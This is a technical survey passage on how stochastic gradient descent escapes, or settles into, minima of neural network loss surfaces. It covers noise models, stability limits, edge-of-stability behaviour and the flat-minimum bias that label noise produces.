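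Mori and colleagues trained a network with ten hidden units to separate odd from even MNIST digits until its loss levelled off at about 0.035. They then continued training with a batch size of 10 and several learning rates, and recorded how long the loss took to first rise above a chosen threshold. Over 100 runs at each setting, the average time followed a power law in the threshold. The predicted exponents matched the measured ones when they set n = 9, close to a rough estimate of 10 from the eigenvalues.

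This test supports the account of how the loss fluctuates, but it does not show that runs escape a minimum, because a run can exceed a loss threshold without crossing into another basin. Mori and colleagues used thresholds because barrier crossings are hard to identify in practice. The same problem affects much of the evidence in this area.

### Escape in a single jump

All the calculations so far assume that SGD climbs the barrier in many small steps. Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019), in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*, argued that this assumption cannot explain a preference for wide minima. Under Gaussian noise, the escape time depends exponentially on the barrier's height but only polynomially on its width, so SGD should prefer deep minima. They proposed that gradient noise is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are much more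 common than in a Gaussian distribution.

In their model, the probability of an error larger than u falls as u^(−α), with a tail index α below 2. The variance of such noise is infinite. The continuous equation becomes

dθ = −∇L dt + σ η^((α−1)/α) dZ

where σ now sets the scale of the noise and Z is a random process that moves in sudden jumps. One large jump can carry the parameters past the barrier without a climb, so the height no longer matters.

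If an error exceeds u with probability u^(−α), a step of size η times the error covers a distance w with probability (η/w)^α, so a run takes about (w/η)^α steps to leave a basin of width w. With α = 1.5 and η = 0.01, this is about 1,000 steps for a width of 1 and 32 steps for a width of 0.1. Dudukalov and colleagues show that in one dimension, as η shrinks, runs much shorter than η^(−α) steps converge to the minimum of the basin where they started. For runs of about η^(−α) steps, they cite earlier work in which runs move between minima and spend time in each in proportion to its width.

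| Noise model | Main factor in the escape time | What keeps a run in a minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Constant and equal in all directions (Kramers) | exp[2BΔL/(ησ²)] | A high barrier |
| Proportional to the Hessian (Xie and colleagues) | exp[(2BΔL/η)(s/λ + (1 − s)/κ)] | A high barrier and low curvature |
| Proportional to the Hessian and the loss (Mori and colleagues) | (L_b/L_a)^(B/(ηλ) + 1 − n/2) | Low loss at the bottom, low curvature and few steep directions |
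| Heavy-tailed (Şimşekli and colleagues) | (w/η)^α | A wide basin |

The models differ most at small learning rates. If η falls by a factor of ten, the wait rises by a factor of 32 under heavy-tailed noise with α = 1.5, while under Kramers' law a wait of order e¹⁰ becomes one of order e¹⁰⁰.

#### Is gradient noise heavy-tailed?

Şimşekli and colleagues estimated the tail index for fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and found heavy tails in every case. Larger batches barely changed the index, although averaging more independent errors with finite variance should make the result more Gaussian. A longer study, *On the Heavy-Tailed Theory of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), reports the same pattern.

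Xie and colleagues objected that these experiments pooled the errors in all the parameters as if they came from one distribution, although some parameters have much noisier gradients than others. Suppose the errors are Gaussian for every parameter, with standard deviation 0.1 for 99% of parameters and 10 for the remaining 1%. In the pooled data, errors beyond four standard deviations are about 100 times as common as in a Gaussian distribution, although no single parameter's errors have heavy tails. When Xie and colleagues measured the noise across batches instead, it looked close to Gaussian for batch sizes above about 16.

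Li and colleagues proved that the original measurement method can classify Gaussian noise as non-Gaussian, and *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* also finds that the noise has finite variance. Other researchers have since fitted a separate tail index to each parameter and again found heavy tails, so the dispute is unresolved.

Gradient noise cannot have infinite variance when training on a fixed dataset, because at any given θ there are finitely many batches and the largest error among them is finite. Heavy tails can therefore hold only over a limited range of error sizes, and escape in a single jump requires that range to reach errors of about w/η. For w = 1 and η = 0.01, the error in one batch gradient would have to be about 100. A histogram that is non-Gaussian at smaller errors does not show that such jumps occur.

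Heavy-tailed parameter values are also weak evidence for heavy-tailed gradient noise, because Gaussian noise can produce them too. In the model of Mori and colleagues, every gradient error is Gaussian, but the errors are typically larger where the loss is higher. If a run happens to move uphill, the errors therefore grow and may carry it further. The parameters settle into a distribution with a power-law tail.

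### The time to reach the best minimum

A surface with several minima may require several escapes. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Convergence Time of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Landscapes*, calculated how long SGD takes on average to get close to the global minimum. For small learning rates, the answer is

mean number of steps ≈ exp(E/η)

where E depends on the starting point, the barriers and the noise. They proved upper and lower bounds of this form, with exponents that can be as close together as one likes if η is small enough.

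The method treats each minimum and saddle as a node in a network of possible moves. It penalises only uphill moves, and for constant Gaussian noise the penalty is proportional to the increase in loss. It works directly with discrete SGD steps and uses the full distribution of the gradient error, so it avoids two of the approximations in the continuous equation.

The mean time to reach the global minimum can depend on regions off the direct route. In the main example of Azizian and colleagues, SGD starts at the middle of three minima. The global minimum is on one side, and a dead end, deeper than the middle minimum, is on the other. Suppose the pass to the global minimum is 10T above the middle minimum and 15T above the dead end. A direct escape takes a time of order e¹⁰, or 22,000, but the mean is of order e¹⁵, or 3.3 million, because long stays in the dead end dominate the average. Azizian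 and colleagues ran SGD 500 times at each of several learning rates η on such a surface. The logarithm of the mean time grew linearly with 1/η, with a slope close to the predicted one.

The theorem assumes noise in every direction at every point. Barbieri, Bonforte and Ibarrondo (2025) explain in *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?* that overparameterised networks violate this assumption, because the N single-example gradients deviate from their mean in at most N − 1 independent directions, fewer than the number of parameters. They proved that noise in one direction is enough for a finite mean exit time, provided its variance stays above a fixed level throughout the region. A region that contains an exact fit fails even this weaker condition. Their upper bound on the exit time is exponential in B/η, while their lower bound is only proportional to B/η, so the true time could lie anywhere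 in a very wide range.

### Valley hopping that freezes

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, looked for movement between basins in real training runs. They trained a small fully connected network on MNIST with SGD, using a batch size of 50 and a learning rate of 0.05. At many points in the run, they copied the network and continued training the copy with full-batch descent. Without noise, each copy descends to the bottom of the basin it is in, so its endpoint identifies the basin that the SGD run occupied at that point.

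On average over 20 repeated runs, copies made later ended at flatter solutions with lower test loss than copies made early. Yang and colleagues define flatness as the inverse of the geometric mean of the ten largest Hessian eigenvalues.

To find when the hopping stopped, Yang and colleagues compared which test images each endpoint misclassified. Unlike the distance between two sets of weights, this comparison doesn't depend on the order of the hidden units. Endpoints from early copies made quite different mistakes, but endpoints from copies made after a certain point all made nearly the same ones. They call this point the freezing time. In most settings it came no later than when the network first classified every training image correctly.

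They then varied the learning rate from 0.002 to 0.1 and the batch size from 10 to 500, with 20 runs from the same initial weights at each setting. Stronger noise, measured by η/B, had three effects:

- The run froze later, with time measured as steps multiplied by η.
- The endpoints of repeated runs lay further apart.
- The endpoints were flatter on average.

Test accuracy changed little. The best run out of 20 improved with stronger noise, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the wider range of solutions within reach. But the best of 20 is a poor guide to what a single run gains. Most networks also do well on MNIST, which leaves little room for a difference. They add results for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, but the main experiments all use MNIST, which is a small problem.

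#### Why later freezing could favour flatness

Yang and colleagues explain the results with a two-parameter model. One parameter measures progress in training. As it increases, a single valley splits into a sharp branch and a flat one, the barrier between them rises, and both branches get flatter. The noise varies with the Hessian, so it is weaker in the flat branch, and a run is less likely to leave that branch.

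At a fixed stage of training, stronger noise weakens the preference for the flat branch because it makes both branches easier to leave. If the flat branch has half the curvature of the sharp one, the formula can give it a 91% share of runs at one noise level and 79% at twice that level. But stronger noise also lets runs keep switching branches until a later stage, when the barrier is higher and the difference between the branches matters more. When this delay is included, doubling the noise raises the flat branch's share from 91% to 94%. Constant noise of equal strength in both branches would give a share of 67%.

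The model reproduces the measured trends, but Yang and colleagues chose a loss surface where the valleys flatten and the barrier grows during training. The model shows that delayed freezing can favour flat minima, but not that it is the main reason networks reach them.

The branching experiment also has a simpler explanation than escape from a minimum. While SGD is still high on a slope, it can cross from one basin to another where the barrier between them is low or absent. Full-batch descent would then end in a different valley even if SGD had never settled in the first one. Such a crossing is easier than a Kramers escape, and it fits the finding that hopping stops early.

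Some of the extra flatness may have other causes. In ReLU networks, scaling one layer's weights up and another's down can change the curvature without changing the output. Yang and colleagues say this explains part of the increase in flatness during full-batch training. They argue that it affects all the copies similarly, so it should not create the difference between early and late ones.

### Do large networks get trapped?

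The exponential escape times matter for training only if it reaches minima that are worth leaving and deep enough to trap it. Şimşekli and colleagues cite observations that SGD does not cross barriers, except perhaps at the very start of training. In their own measurements, the tail index falls quickly early in training and accuracy then rises suddenly, which they take as a sign that SGD crosses barriers early on.

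Researchers have proved that some models have no bad minima. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) studies tree tensor networks, which extend linear networks by letting branches of a tree multiply their outputs together. If such a network can fit the target exactly, every local minimum that also has the smallest possible weights for its output is a global minimum. From any point that is not optimal, some path leads to lower loss without the loss rising along the way.

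These networks can still be very hard to train. One difficult target is parity, which is whether a list contains an odd or even number of ones. For n inputs, Furman and colleagues found a saddle so flat that the expansion of the loss shows no descent below order n/2. If training stalls there, a theory of barrier crossing does not explain why.

No general guarantee of this kind exists for ordinary networks. Furman and colleagues cite proofs that some nonlinear networks have bad local minima, and note that the proofs of downhill paths for many standard networks require extreme overparameterisation. Yang and colleagues found higher loss along paths that interpolate between their endpoints, but other paths between the same endpoints may avoid this barrier. Xie and colleagues cite experiments that found both nearly flat paths between minima and paths over high saddles.

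Azizian and colleagues connect the two possibilities to training time. If a surface has no bad minima, E is zero and the time to reach the global minimum is no longer exponential in 1/η. If its bad minima are shallow, a bound on their depth also bounds the time. Adding parameters could therefore speed up training by removing barriers, without any change in the noise.

Noise strong enough to carry SGD over a barrier also raises the average loss substantially. At an effective temperature T, noise of constant strength raises it by about T/2 for every direction in which the surface curves upwards. With 1,000 such directions, the loss sits about 500T above the minimum, while the barrier in the table is only 10T high. Even if noise acts in only 20 steep directions, the excess is 10T, as large as the barrier. Lowering the learning rate removes the excess but also leaves no realistic chance of escape.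 SGD can leave a sharp minimum much faster when the learning rate is too high for the curvature, because its steps then overshoot by growing amounts and it doesn't need noise to carry it over the barrier.

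## Minima that become unstable under noise

SGD can leave an unstable minimum because its steps overshoot the bottom and tend to land further away on the other side. Even a tiny displacement soon becomes large, so escape doesn't require the rare series of gradient errors that SGD needs to cross a barrier.

### The full-batch limit

As at a saddle point, each step of full-batch descent multiplies a displacement along a direction with curvature λ by 1 − ηλ. The displacement shrinks when this factor lies between −1 and 1, so with positive curvature it grows once λ exceeds 2/η. Full-batch descent can therefore settle only at a minimum whose sharpness is below 2/η.

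With a learning rate of η = 0.1, the stability limit on curvature is 2/η = 20. At a minimum with curvature 25, each step multiplies the displacement by −1.5, so a displacement of one millionth reaches 1 in about 34 steps. If the barrier is 100 times higher and the loss stays quadratic with the same curvature, the displacement must grow ten times as large to escape, which takes only about six more steps. In Kramers' law, the same change multiplies the exponent in the escape time by 100.

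Theorists call this test linear stability because it treats the gradient as proportional to the displacement from the minimum. It also applies to SGD at a minimum where the model fits every training example exactly. Every single-example gradient is zero there, so stability depends on how quickly these gradients grow nearby.

### Two examples with different curvatures

Suppose a model with one parameter fits its two training examples exactly. The loss on the first example has curvature 0 and the loss on the second has curvature 20, so the average loss has curvature 10. Full-batch gradient descent is stable up to a learning rate of η = 0.2. At η = 0.15, each step halves the parameter's displacement from the minimum and flips its sign.

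When SGD uses one example at a time with η = 0.15, a step on the first example, which has zero curvature, leaves the displacement unchanged. A step on the second, which has curvature 20, multiplies it by 1 − 0.15 × 20 = −2. The mean squared displacement therefore grows by a factor of (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5 per step. It grows unless η is at most 0.1, half the full-batch limit. If both curvatures are 10, every SGD step equals a full-batch step and both limits are 0.2.

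Wu, Ma and E (2018), in *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning*, give the general formula for one dimension. Let a be the average curvature and s the standard deviation of the curvature across examples, which they call the non-uniformity. For independent draws, each step multiplies the mean squared displacement by

(1 − ηa)² + η²s²/B

This is at most 1 when η ≤ 2a/(a² + s²/B). The table gives that limit for large datasets in which half the examples have one curvature and half have the other.

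| Curvatures | B = 1 | B = 4 | B = 16 | Full batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 5 and 15 | 0.16 | 0.188 | 0.197 | 0.2 |
| 0 and 20 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.188 | 0.2 |

The same pattern holds in many dimensions. *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD* (2023) proves that a smaller batch can only lower the stability limit, and finds that the limit is already very close to the full-batch value at moderate batch sizes. The limit is the same as for an algorithm that takes a single-example step with probability about 1/B, where B is the batch size, and a full-batch step otherwise.

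A few extreme runs can dominate a mean square, as they did at the saddle points where noise traps SGD. When the per-example curvatures are 5 and 15 and η = 0.25, each single-example step multiplies the displacement by −0.25 or −2.75. A typical pair of steps shrinks the displacement to about 0.69 of its size, so most runs converge, even though the mean square grows and full-batch descent diverges. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) instead defines stability by whether SGD has a positive probability of converging to solutions near the minimum. The mean-square test is stricter, but it may be the better guide in practice, because a real loss surface is quadratic only near the minimum and a run that makes one large excursion may not return.

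### Sharp minima and uneven minima

SGD can escape one of two minima that are equally stable under full-batch descent. Wu, Ma and E built a one-dimensional loss from two examples, with minima at 0 and 1 that both have an average curvature of 2. Both examples have curvature 2 at the first minimum, but their curvatures at the second are 0.2 and 3.8. With η = 0.7, full-batch descent converged to whichever minimum it started near. SGD always left the minimum at 1 and settled at 0, even when it started 0.00001 away from 1.

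In many dimensions, their analysis gives two approximate limits when B is much smaller than N:

- The sharpness must be at most 2/η.
- The non-uniformity must be at most √B/η.

A higher learning rate tightens both limits, but a smaller batch tightens only the second. The noise scale η/B therefore does not determine stability here. If the learning rate doubles, the batch must be four times as large, rather than twice, to keep the limit on non-uniformity unchanged.

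Wu, Ma and E tested these limits on small networks with squared loss and 1,000 training images. Full-batch descent usually ended just below the limit on sharpness. On FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing images, learning rates of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5 gave sharpness of 39.3, 19.6 and 3.9, against limits of 40, 20 and 4. At a learning rate of 0.01, however, the sharpness was only 53.5 and the limit was 200, so the limit can be too high to constrain sharpness when the learning rate is low.

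SGD found solutions with lower non-uniformity than full-batch training did. On two classes of CIFAR-10 with η = 0.01, non-uniformity was about 350 after full-batch training and about 100 with a batch size of 4, for which the limit is 200. Smaller batches also gave lower sharpness, which the theory does not directly predict because its limit on sharpness is the same for every batch size. The likely reason is that sharpness and non-uniformity were roughly proportional across the trained networks, though the theory does not explain why.

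They also predicted which runs would leave a given minimum. Full-batch training with a learning rate of η = 0.1 on FashionMNIST images, 200 of which had random labels, reached a solution with a non-uniformity of 51.7. At this learning rate, the stability limit on non-uniformity is 20 for batches of 4 and 100 for batches of 100. When they switched to SGD, the run with batches of 4 left the solution within a few steps and the run with batches of 100 stayed.

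### A bound on all the curvatures together

A minimum can also be unstable because it has many moderately steep directions. Wu, Wang and Su measure the total steepness by the Frobenius norm of the Hessian, ‖H‖, which is the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. They prove that SGD can be linearly stable at an exact fit only if

‖H‖ ≤ (1/η) √(B/μ)

where μ is a lower bound on the alignment factor, which measures how strong the noise is in the steep directions relative to the loss. The proof is short:

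1. After one step, the expected loss is the sum of a full-batch part, which cannot be negative, and a noise part equal to (η²/2B) times the trace of HΣ.
2. By the definition of the alignment factor, the trace of HΣ is at least 2μL‖H‖².
3. The expected loss after the step is therefore at least (η²μ‖H‖²/B) times the loss before it. If that multiplier exceeds 1, the loss grows exponentially.

In the example with curvatures of 0 and 20, μ is 1 and the bound gives η ≤ 0.1, which is the exact limit. Now suppose a minimum has 100 directions with curvature 10, and let η = 0.1, B = 4 and μ = 1. Full-batch descent is stable because the sharpness is half the limit of 20. But ‖H‖ is 100, five times the SGD bound of 20, so the expected loss under SGD grows at least 25-fold per step.

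The bound does not depend on the number of parameters d. If noise of the same total variance were spread evenly over all directions, the same argument would only limit the trace of the Hessian to √(dB)/η, which loosens as the model grows. The exponential growth also requires noise that increases with the loss. Wu, Wang and Su show that with noise of bounded strength and η below the full-batch limit, the expected loss could grow at most linearly with the number of steps.

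The theorem assumes squared loss, an exact fit, a quadratic surface near the minimum and an alignment factor that stays above μ. The test used four kinds of model, each trained with full-batch descent until it had nearly converged, then switched to SGD at the same learning rate. In every model, SGD reached a region of high loss within ten steps. Escape was also exponentially fast for two deep image networks, VGG-19 and ResNet-110, on the full CIFAR-10 training set. Barrier crossing is far too slow to explain these escapes. The exponential growth continued well outside the region where the quadratic approximation holds, which the theory does not explain.

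### The edge of stability in full-batch training

Jeremy Cohen and co-authors tracked sharpness during full-batch descent in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021). The sharpness rose steadily, a trend called progressive sharpening, until it reached 2/η, where η is the learning rate. It then hovered around that value while the loss kept falling, with many short rises, whereas on a quadratic surface the run would have diverged. When Cohen and co-authors lowered the learning rate mid-run, the sharpness rose again and levelled off at the new, higher limit. Full-batch descent thus drifts towards sharper regions until it reaches the limit set by the learning rate.

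Divergence does not follow because real surfaces are not quadratic. *Rod Flow* (2026) uses the loss Sv²/2 − Qv⁴/4, which has curvature S at the bottom and less further out. A run jumps back and forth between v and −v when a single step covers exactly 2v, which happens at

v² = (S − 2/η)/Q

With S = 25, Q = 100 and η = 0.1, small displacements grow by half at each step, but the growth stops at about 0.22.

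In a network, this bouncing also moves the parameters to places with lower sharpness. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, describe the mechanism, which Damian, Nichani and Lee worked out in an earlier paper. If x is the displacement along the steepest direction and S is the sharpness, the bouncing adds about Sx²/2 to the loss. Gradient descent can reduce this extra loss by moving sideways to a place where S is smaller. Each step therefore changes the sharpness by about

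η(α − βx²/2)

α is the rate of progressive sharpening, and β is the squared length of the gradient of S, excluding its component along the steepest direction. The two effects balance when x² = 2α/β. If the bouncing is weaker than that, the sharpness rises above 2/η and the bouncing grows. If it is stronger, the sharpness falls and the bouncing dies down.

### Batch sharpness

Under SGD, full-batch sharpness usually levels off below 2/η, and smaller batches give lower levels. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, looked for a different quantity that does settle at 2/η. Write g for the gradient on a batch and H_B for the Hessian of the loss on that same batch. Their *batch sharpness* is

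mean[gᵀ H_B g] / mean[|g|²]

with both averages over batches. It measures the curvature that each batch has along its own gradient, and it gives more weight to batches with large gradients. In the example with curvatures of 0 and 20, the flat example has no gradient and does not count, so the batch sharpness at B = 1 is 20, while the ordinary sharpness is 10. Setting it equal to 2/η gives the correct limit of 0.1.

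This agreement does not always hold. For curvatures of 5 and 15, the batch sharpness is 14, which would put the learning-rate limit at 0.143, but the mean-square limit is 0.16. Andreyev and Beneventano prove that training becomes unstable when batch sharpness exceeds 2/η by a sufficient margin. In this example, at η = 0.15, batch sharpness is 5% above 2/η, but the mean squared displacement still shrinks by 19% per step.

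Andreyev and Beneventano trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a ResNet on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared loss. Batch sharpness rose to about the limit of 2/η and stayed there, whatever the batch size.

They then changed the learning rate or batch size partway through training. Raising the learning rate or reducing the batch size made the loss jump, after which batch sharpness settled at the limit 2/η again and full-batch sharpness was lower. Lowering the learning rate or enlarging the batch restarted progressive sharpening. The response to a smaller batch is the most informative because changing the batch size alters neither the full-batch loss surface nor the limit. If full-batch sharpness controlled stability, reducing the batch size would not have made the loss jump.

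The jump in the loss also distinguishes instability from SGD's ordinary fluctuations around a minimum. A slightly higher learning rate makes those fluctuations slightly larger, but it doesn't move the parameters to a different region.

### The gap below 2/η

Liao and colleagues derived a formula for how far full-batch sharpness settles below 2/η. They treat SGD as full-batch descent with random errors added to the gradient. Let y be the sharpness minus 2/η, and let σ² be the variance of the batch gradient along the steepest direction. On average, one step changes the two quantities that matter as follows:

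- x² becomes (1 + ηy)² x² + η²σ²
- y becomes y + η(α − βx²/2)

Once training has settled, neither average changes. The second line then requires an average x² of 2α/β, the same as without noise. The first requires the factor (1 + ηy)² to be below 1, to make room for what the noise adds at every step. If ηy is small, (1 + ηy)² is about 1 + 2ηy, and solving for y gives

gap = ηβσ²/(4α)

In full-batch gradient descent, oscillations can sustain themselves only at a sharpness of about 2/η. In SGD, noise supplies part of the oscillation, so the balance occurs at a lower sharpness. Since σ² is roughly proportional to 1/B, the gap between this sharpness and 2/η should be too.

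Liao and colleagues tested this on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with η = 0.01, where 2/η is 200.

| Network | Full batch | B = 1,000 | B = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 207.8 | 207.4 | 190.8 |
| Convolutional | 202 | – | 131 |

For the fully connected network, the gap between SGD and full-batch training fell as B^(−1.27), somewhat faster than the predicted 1/B. Sampling without replacement explains a little of the difference, because it makes the expected exponent about −1.07 over this range of batch sizes. The absolute size of the gap is untested because α is hard to measure. Liao and colleagues instead scaled βσ² to match the gap at B = 50 and checked that the two fell together as the batch grew. The convolutional network is also outside the formula's range, because its sharpness of 131 makes ηy about −0.7, which is too large in magnitude for the approximation in the last step.

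#### Does the curvature have to vary between batches?

Liao and colleagues add noise only to the gradient. According to Andreyev and Beneventano, that is not enough to keep the sharpness well below 2/η. They compared SGD at a batch size of 16 with several noisy versions of full-batch descent. Giving the examples random weights, which changes the curvature as well as the gradient from step to step, kept the sharpness that low. Adding Gaussian noise to the gradient did not. They report that this was true even when the noise had the same covariance as SGD's gradient noise.

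They also found no power law in batch size for the gap, but the disagreement may come partly from how each group measured the gap. Andreyev and Beneventano subtracted the sharpness from 2/η, while Liao and colleagues subtracted it from the full-batch value, which was 4% above 2/η in the fully connected network.

Schmid and Murray include both kinds of noise in their equations for the mean and covariance of the parameters. In one dimension, the variance of the parameter grows or shrinks at the rate

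−2a + η(a² + s²/B)

apart from the constant supply of gradient noise. The rate is zero exactly at the mean-square limit in the first table. Variation in curvature between batches therefore lowers the limit itself, while noise in the gradient alone makes the parameters spread out more but leaves the limit at 2/η. In their equations the spread also has an effect of its own. It adds half the trace of CH to the loss that the average parameters descend, where C is the parameter covariance, and this pushes them towards flatter regions. Noise in the gradient could lower sharpness in that way without changing the limit.

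A related experiment suggests that sharpness can fall without sampling examples. In *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability*, Ghosh, Cong and colleagues (2025) computed the gradient on all the training examples, but at randomly perturbed weights. Sharpness settled below 2/η, and it was lower when the perturbations were larger or when fewer of them were averaged. The experiment does not settle the dispute, because perturbing the weights also changes the curvature at which each gradient is computed.

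### Momentum can loosen or tighten the limit

In full-batch training, momentum raises the limit on sharpness from 2/η to 2(1 + m)/η, where m is the fraction of the previous move that carries over. Successive overshoots point in opposite directions, so they partly cancel. In *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026) found the opposite effect in small batches, where batch sharpness settled at about 2(1 − m)/η. With m = 0.9, the full-batch limit is 19 times the small-batch level.

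They derive an approximate limit on the learning rate in one dimension, with a and s as before:

1/η = a/[2(1 + m)] + (s²/B)/[2a(1 − m)]

The first term comes from the average curvature and the second from its variation between batches. With a batch size of B = 1, momentum of m = 0.9 raises the learning-rate limit from 0.2 to 0.38 for curvatures of 10 and 10, but lowers it from 0.1 to about 0.019 for curvatures of 0 and 20. When the second term dominates, momentum acts like raising the learning rate from η to η/(1 − m), as it does in the noise scale.

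The experiments used small image models and a training set of 8,000 images, for which batches of up to about 16 counted as small. Raising the momentum coefficient m from 0.9 to 0.95 during a run with a batch size of 16 made the loss jump, although the same change would have loosened the limit in full-batch training. SGD without momentum reached about the same sharpness when its learning rate was η/(1 − m), but it followed a different path. Andreyev and colleagues note that much practical training on CIFAR-10 uses batch sizes between the small-batch and large-batch regimes, where the level also lies in between. They have no theorem directly linking batch sharpness to stability with momentum.

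### Flatter minima without noise

A large learning rate limits sharpness even when there is no gradient noise. The earlier model with output ab and a single training example shows how. Let r = ab − 1 be the error. A step changes a to a − ηrb and b to b − ηra, so

a² − b² becomes (a² − b²)(1 − η²r²)

The flattest exact fits have a² = b². As long as ηr is small, each overshoot brings the weights closer to that balance. With η = 0.5, the limit on sharpness is 4. A run that starts near (2, 0.5), where the sharpness is 4.25, bounces across the valley with growing errors, which move it along the valley to a point with sharpness below 4. With very small steps, a² − b² would hardly change and the run would stay near its sharp starting point.

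Wu, Ma and E saw the same effect in a network trained on partly mislabelled images. SGD with batches of 4 escaped a solution that full-batch descent also escaped when they raised its learning rate from 0.1 to 0.3. Test accuracy rose from 71.4% to 72.4% with SGD and to 72.7% with full-batch descent, so in this experiment a higher learning rate helped at least as much as noise.

Limits on curvature do not guarantee a low test error. Wu, Ma and E constructed a case in which the flatter solution has worse test accuracy. *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) proves that stable minima generalise well for particular models, under both full-batch gradient descent and SGD. The limits may also matter less for classifiers trained with cross-entropy loss, because the curvature of the loss approaches zero as the fit improves. A solution can therefore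 become stable late in training without the weights moving to a different valley.

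## How noise chooses among solutions that fit equally well

The stability limits rule out fits that are too sharp or too uneven for the learning rate, but an overparameterised model usually has many stable fits left. Noise can move the parameters slowly and in a consistent direction from one of these fits to another, with no barrier to cross. This drift continues only if some noise remains after the model has fitted the data, which ordinary SGD does not guarantee.

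### Drift along a valley

In the earlier model with output ab and target 1, one step with error r multiplies the imbalance a² − b² by exactly 1 − η²r². Without noise, r is zero on the curve of exact fits, so a and b do not change. The sharpness on this curve, a² + b², is also the trace of the Hessian (the sum of its eigenvalues), because the other eigenvalue is zero.

With label noise, the target at each step becomes 1 + ε, where ε is a fresh random error with standard deviation 0.5. Even on the curve, r² then averages about 0.25. With η = 0.1, the imbalance falls by 0.25% a step and halves in about 280 steps. Positive and negative errors both shrink the imbalance, so the drift never reverses. A run that starts at (2, 0.5), where the trace is 4.25, gets close to (1.06, 0.94), where the trace is 2.01, after about 1,000 steps.

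Finite steps can move the parameters along the valley even though every gradient on the curve points straight across it. Continuous descent towards the valley floor follows curved paths, and the imbalance is constant along each path. A finite step is straight, so it leaves its path and lands on another with a smaller imbalance, which leads down to a flatter fit.

At the flattest fit, (1, 1), the noise also keeps the output ab fluctuating around 1 by about 0.17 until the learning rate or the label noise is reduced.

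### What label noise minimises

Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, proved a general version of this result for squared loss. Under label noise, an exact fit attracts SGD only if no nearby exact fit has a smaller value of

meanᵢ |gᵢ|²

where gᵢ is the gradient of the model's output on example i. This average is the trace of G, which equals the trace of H at an exact fit. The reason takes four steps:

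1. Label noise with variance σ² adds a random multiple of gᵢ to the gradient on example i. Near an exact fit the batch noise therefore has covariance σ²H/B, so its variance along a direction of curvature λ is σ²λ/B.
2. By the earlier formula for a run that has settled in a bowl, the parameter's variance along that direction is ησ²/[B(2 − ηλ)]. For small steps this is about ησ²/(2B), whatever the curvature.
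3. A spread of this size raises the average loss by half the curvature times the variance in each direction. The total increase is (ησ²/4B) times the trace of H.
4. The training loss is the same everywhere on the valley floor, so this extra term decides which way the parameters drift. They move slowly towards a smaller trace.

Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, kept the factor 2 − ηλ from the second step. They found that SGD with label noise approximately descends

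L(θ) + (ησ²/B) · R(θ), with R(θ) = −(1/2η) Σᵢ ln(1 − ηλᵢ/2)

where λᵢ are the Hessian eigenvalues. For small η, R is a quarter of the trace. For larger η, it penalises high curvatures more heavily. The pressure to reduce a curvature is twice the small-step value at ηλ = 1 and 20 times that value at ηλ = 1.9, close to the stability limit of 2.

#### How slow the drift is

The number of steps the drift takes is proportional to B/(η²σ²). In the ab model, lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the halving time from 280 steps to about 28,000. The time to cross a barrier grows exponentially with 1/η, so at low learning rates the drift reaches a flatter fit much faster than barrier crossing does.

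Blanc and colleagues followed the drift for about η^(−1.6) steps, during which the parameters move only about η^0.4, a distance that goes to zero as η does. Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, extended the analysis to η⁻² steps, enough for the parameters to move a distance that does not shrink with η. In the limit of small η, SGD with label noise follows a smooth path along the exact fits, always in the direction that reduces the trace fastest.

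Both later results require substantial conditions. Li and colleagues assume that the minima form a smooth surface with the same number of curved directions everywhere, and that descent without noise reaches this surface from any nearby point. Their theorem describes the limit as η goes to zero. Damian and colleagues allow ordinary learning rates below the stability limit, but the run must start near an exact fit, and the loss must not be too flat near its minima. They prove that SGD comes close to a stationary point of the penalised loss, which may not be the flattest fit overall.

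#### Tests on networks

Blanc and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks on 12 points in the plane. Without label noise, networks from five random starts all passed through the points but followed different curves between them. With label noise, ten runs produced nearly the same simple curve, with straight segments through points that lay on a line. The loss approached zero early, and the curve became simpler over a much longer period. The effect disappeared when they trained only one layer of weights.

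They also tried to recover a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 random measurements. Training error soon reached zero with or without label noise, but only the runs with label noise later reached zero test error.

Damian and colleagues started a ResNet-18 from two parameter settings that classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly but did badly on test images. The first, found by full-batch gradient descent, had 76% test accuracy. The second had 48%, because they had first trained the network to memorise random labels. They then trained from each setting with SGD, replacing labels at random with probability 0.2. Test accuracy rose to the level of ordinary SGD from the first setting and to within 1% of it from the second, while the trace of the Hessian fell.

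Flipping labels also changes the average loss, because it penalises very confident outputs. Training with fixed, softened labels would show how much of the gain comes from that change and how much from the noise.

### The shape of the noise matters

Li and colleagues show that noise of constant strength in every direction instead sends the parameters on a random walk along the valley, with a drift towards a smaller sum of the logarithms of the non-zero curvatures. In the ab model, this drift is too weak to keep the parameters near (1, 1). When a is large, the valley's width is proportional to 1/a, so the stretch from a = 10 to a = 100 has about as much area as the stretch from 1 to 10. The total area is infinite, so the parameters never settle into a stable distribution.

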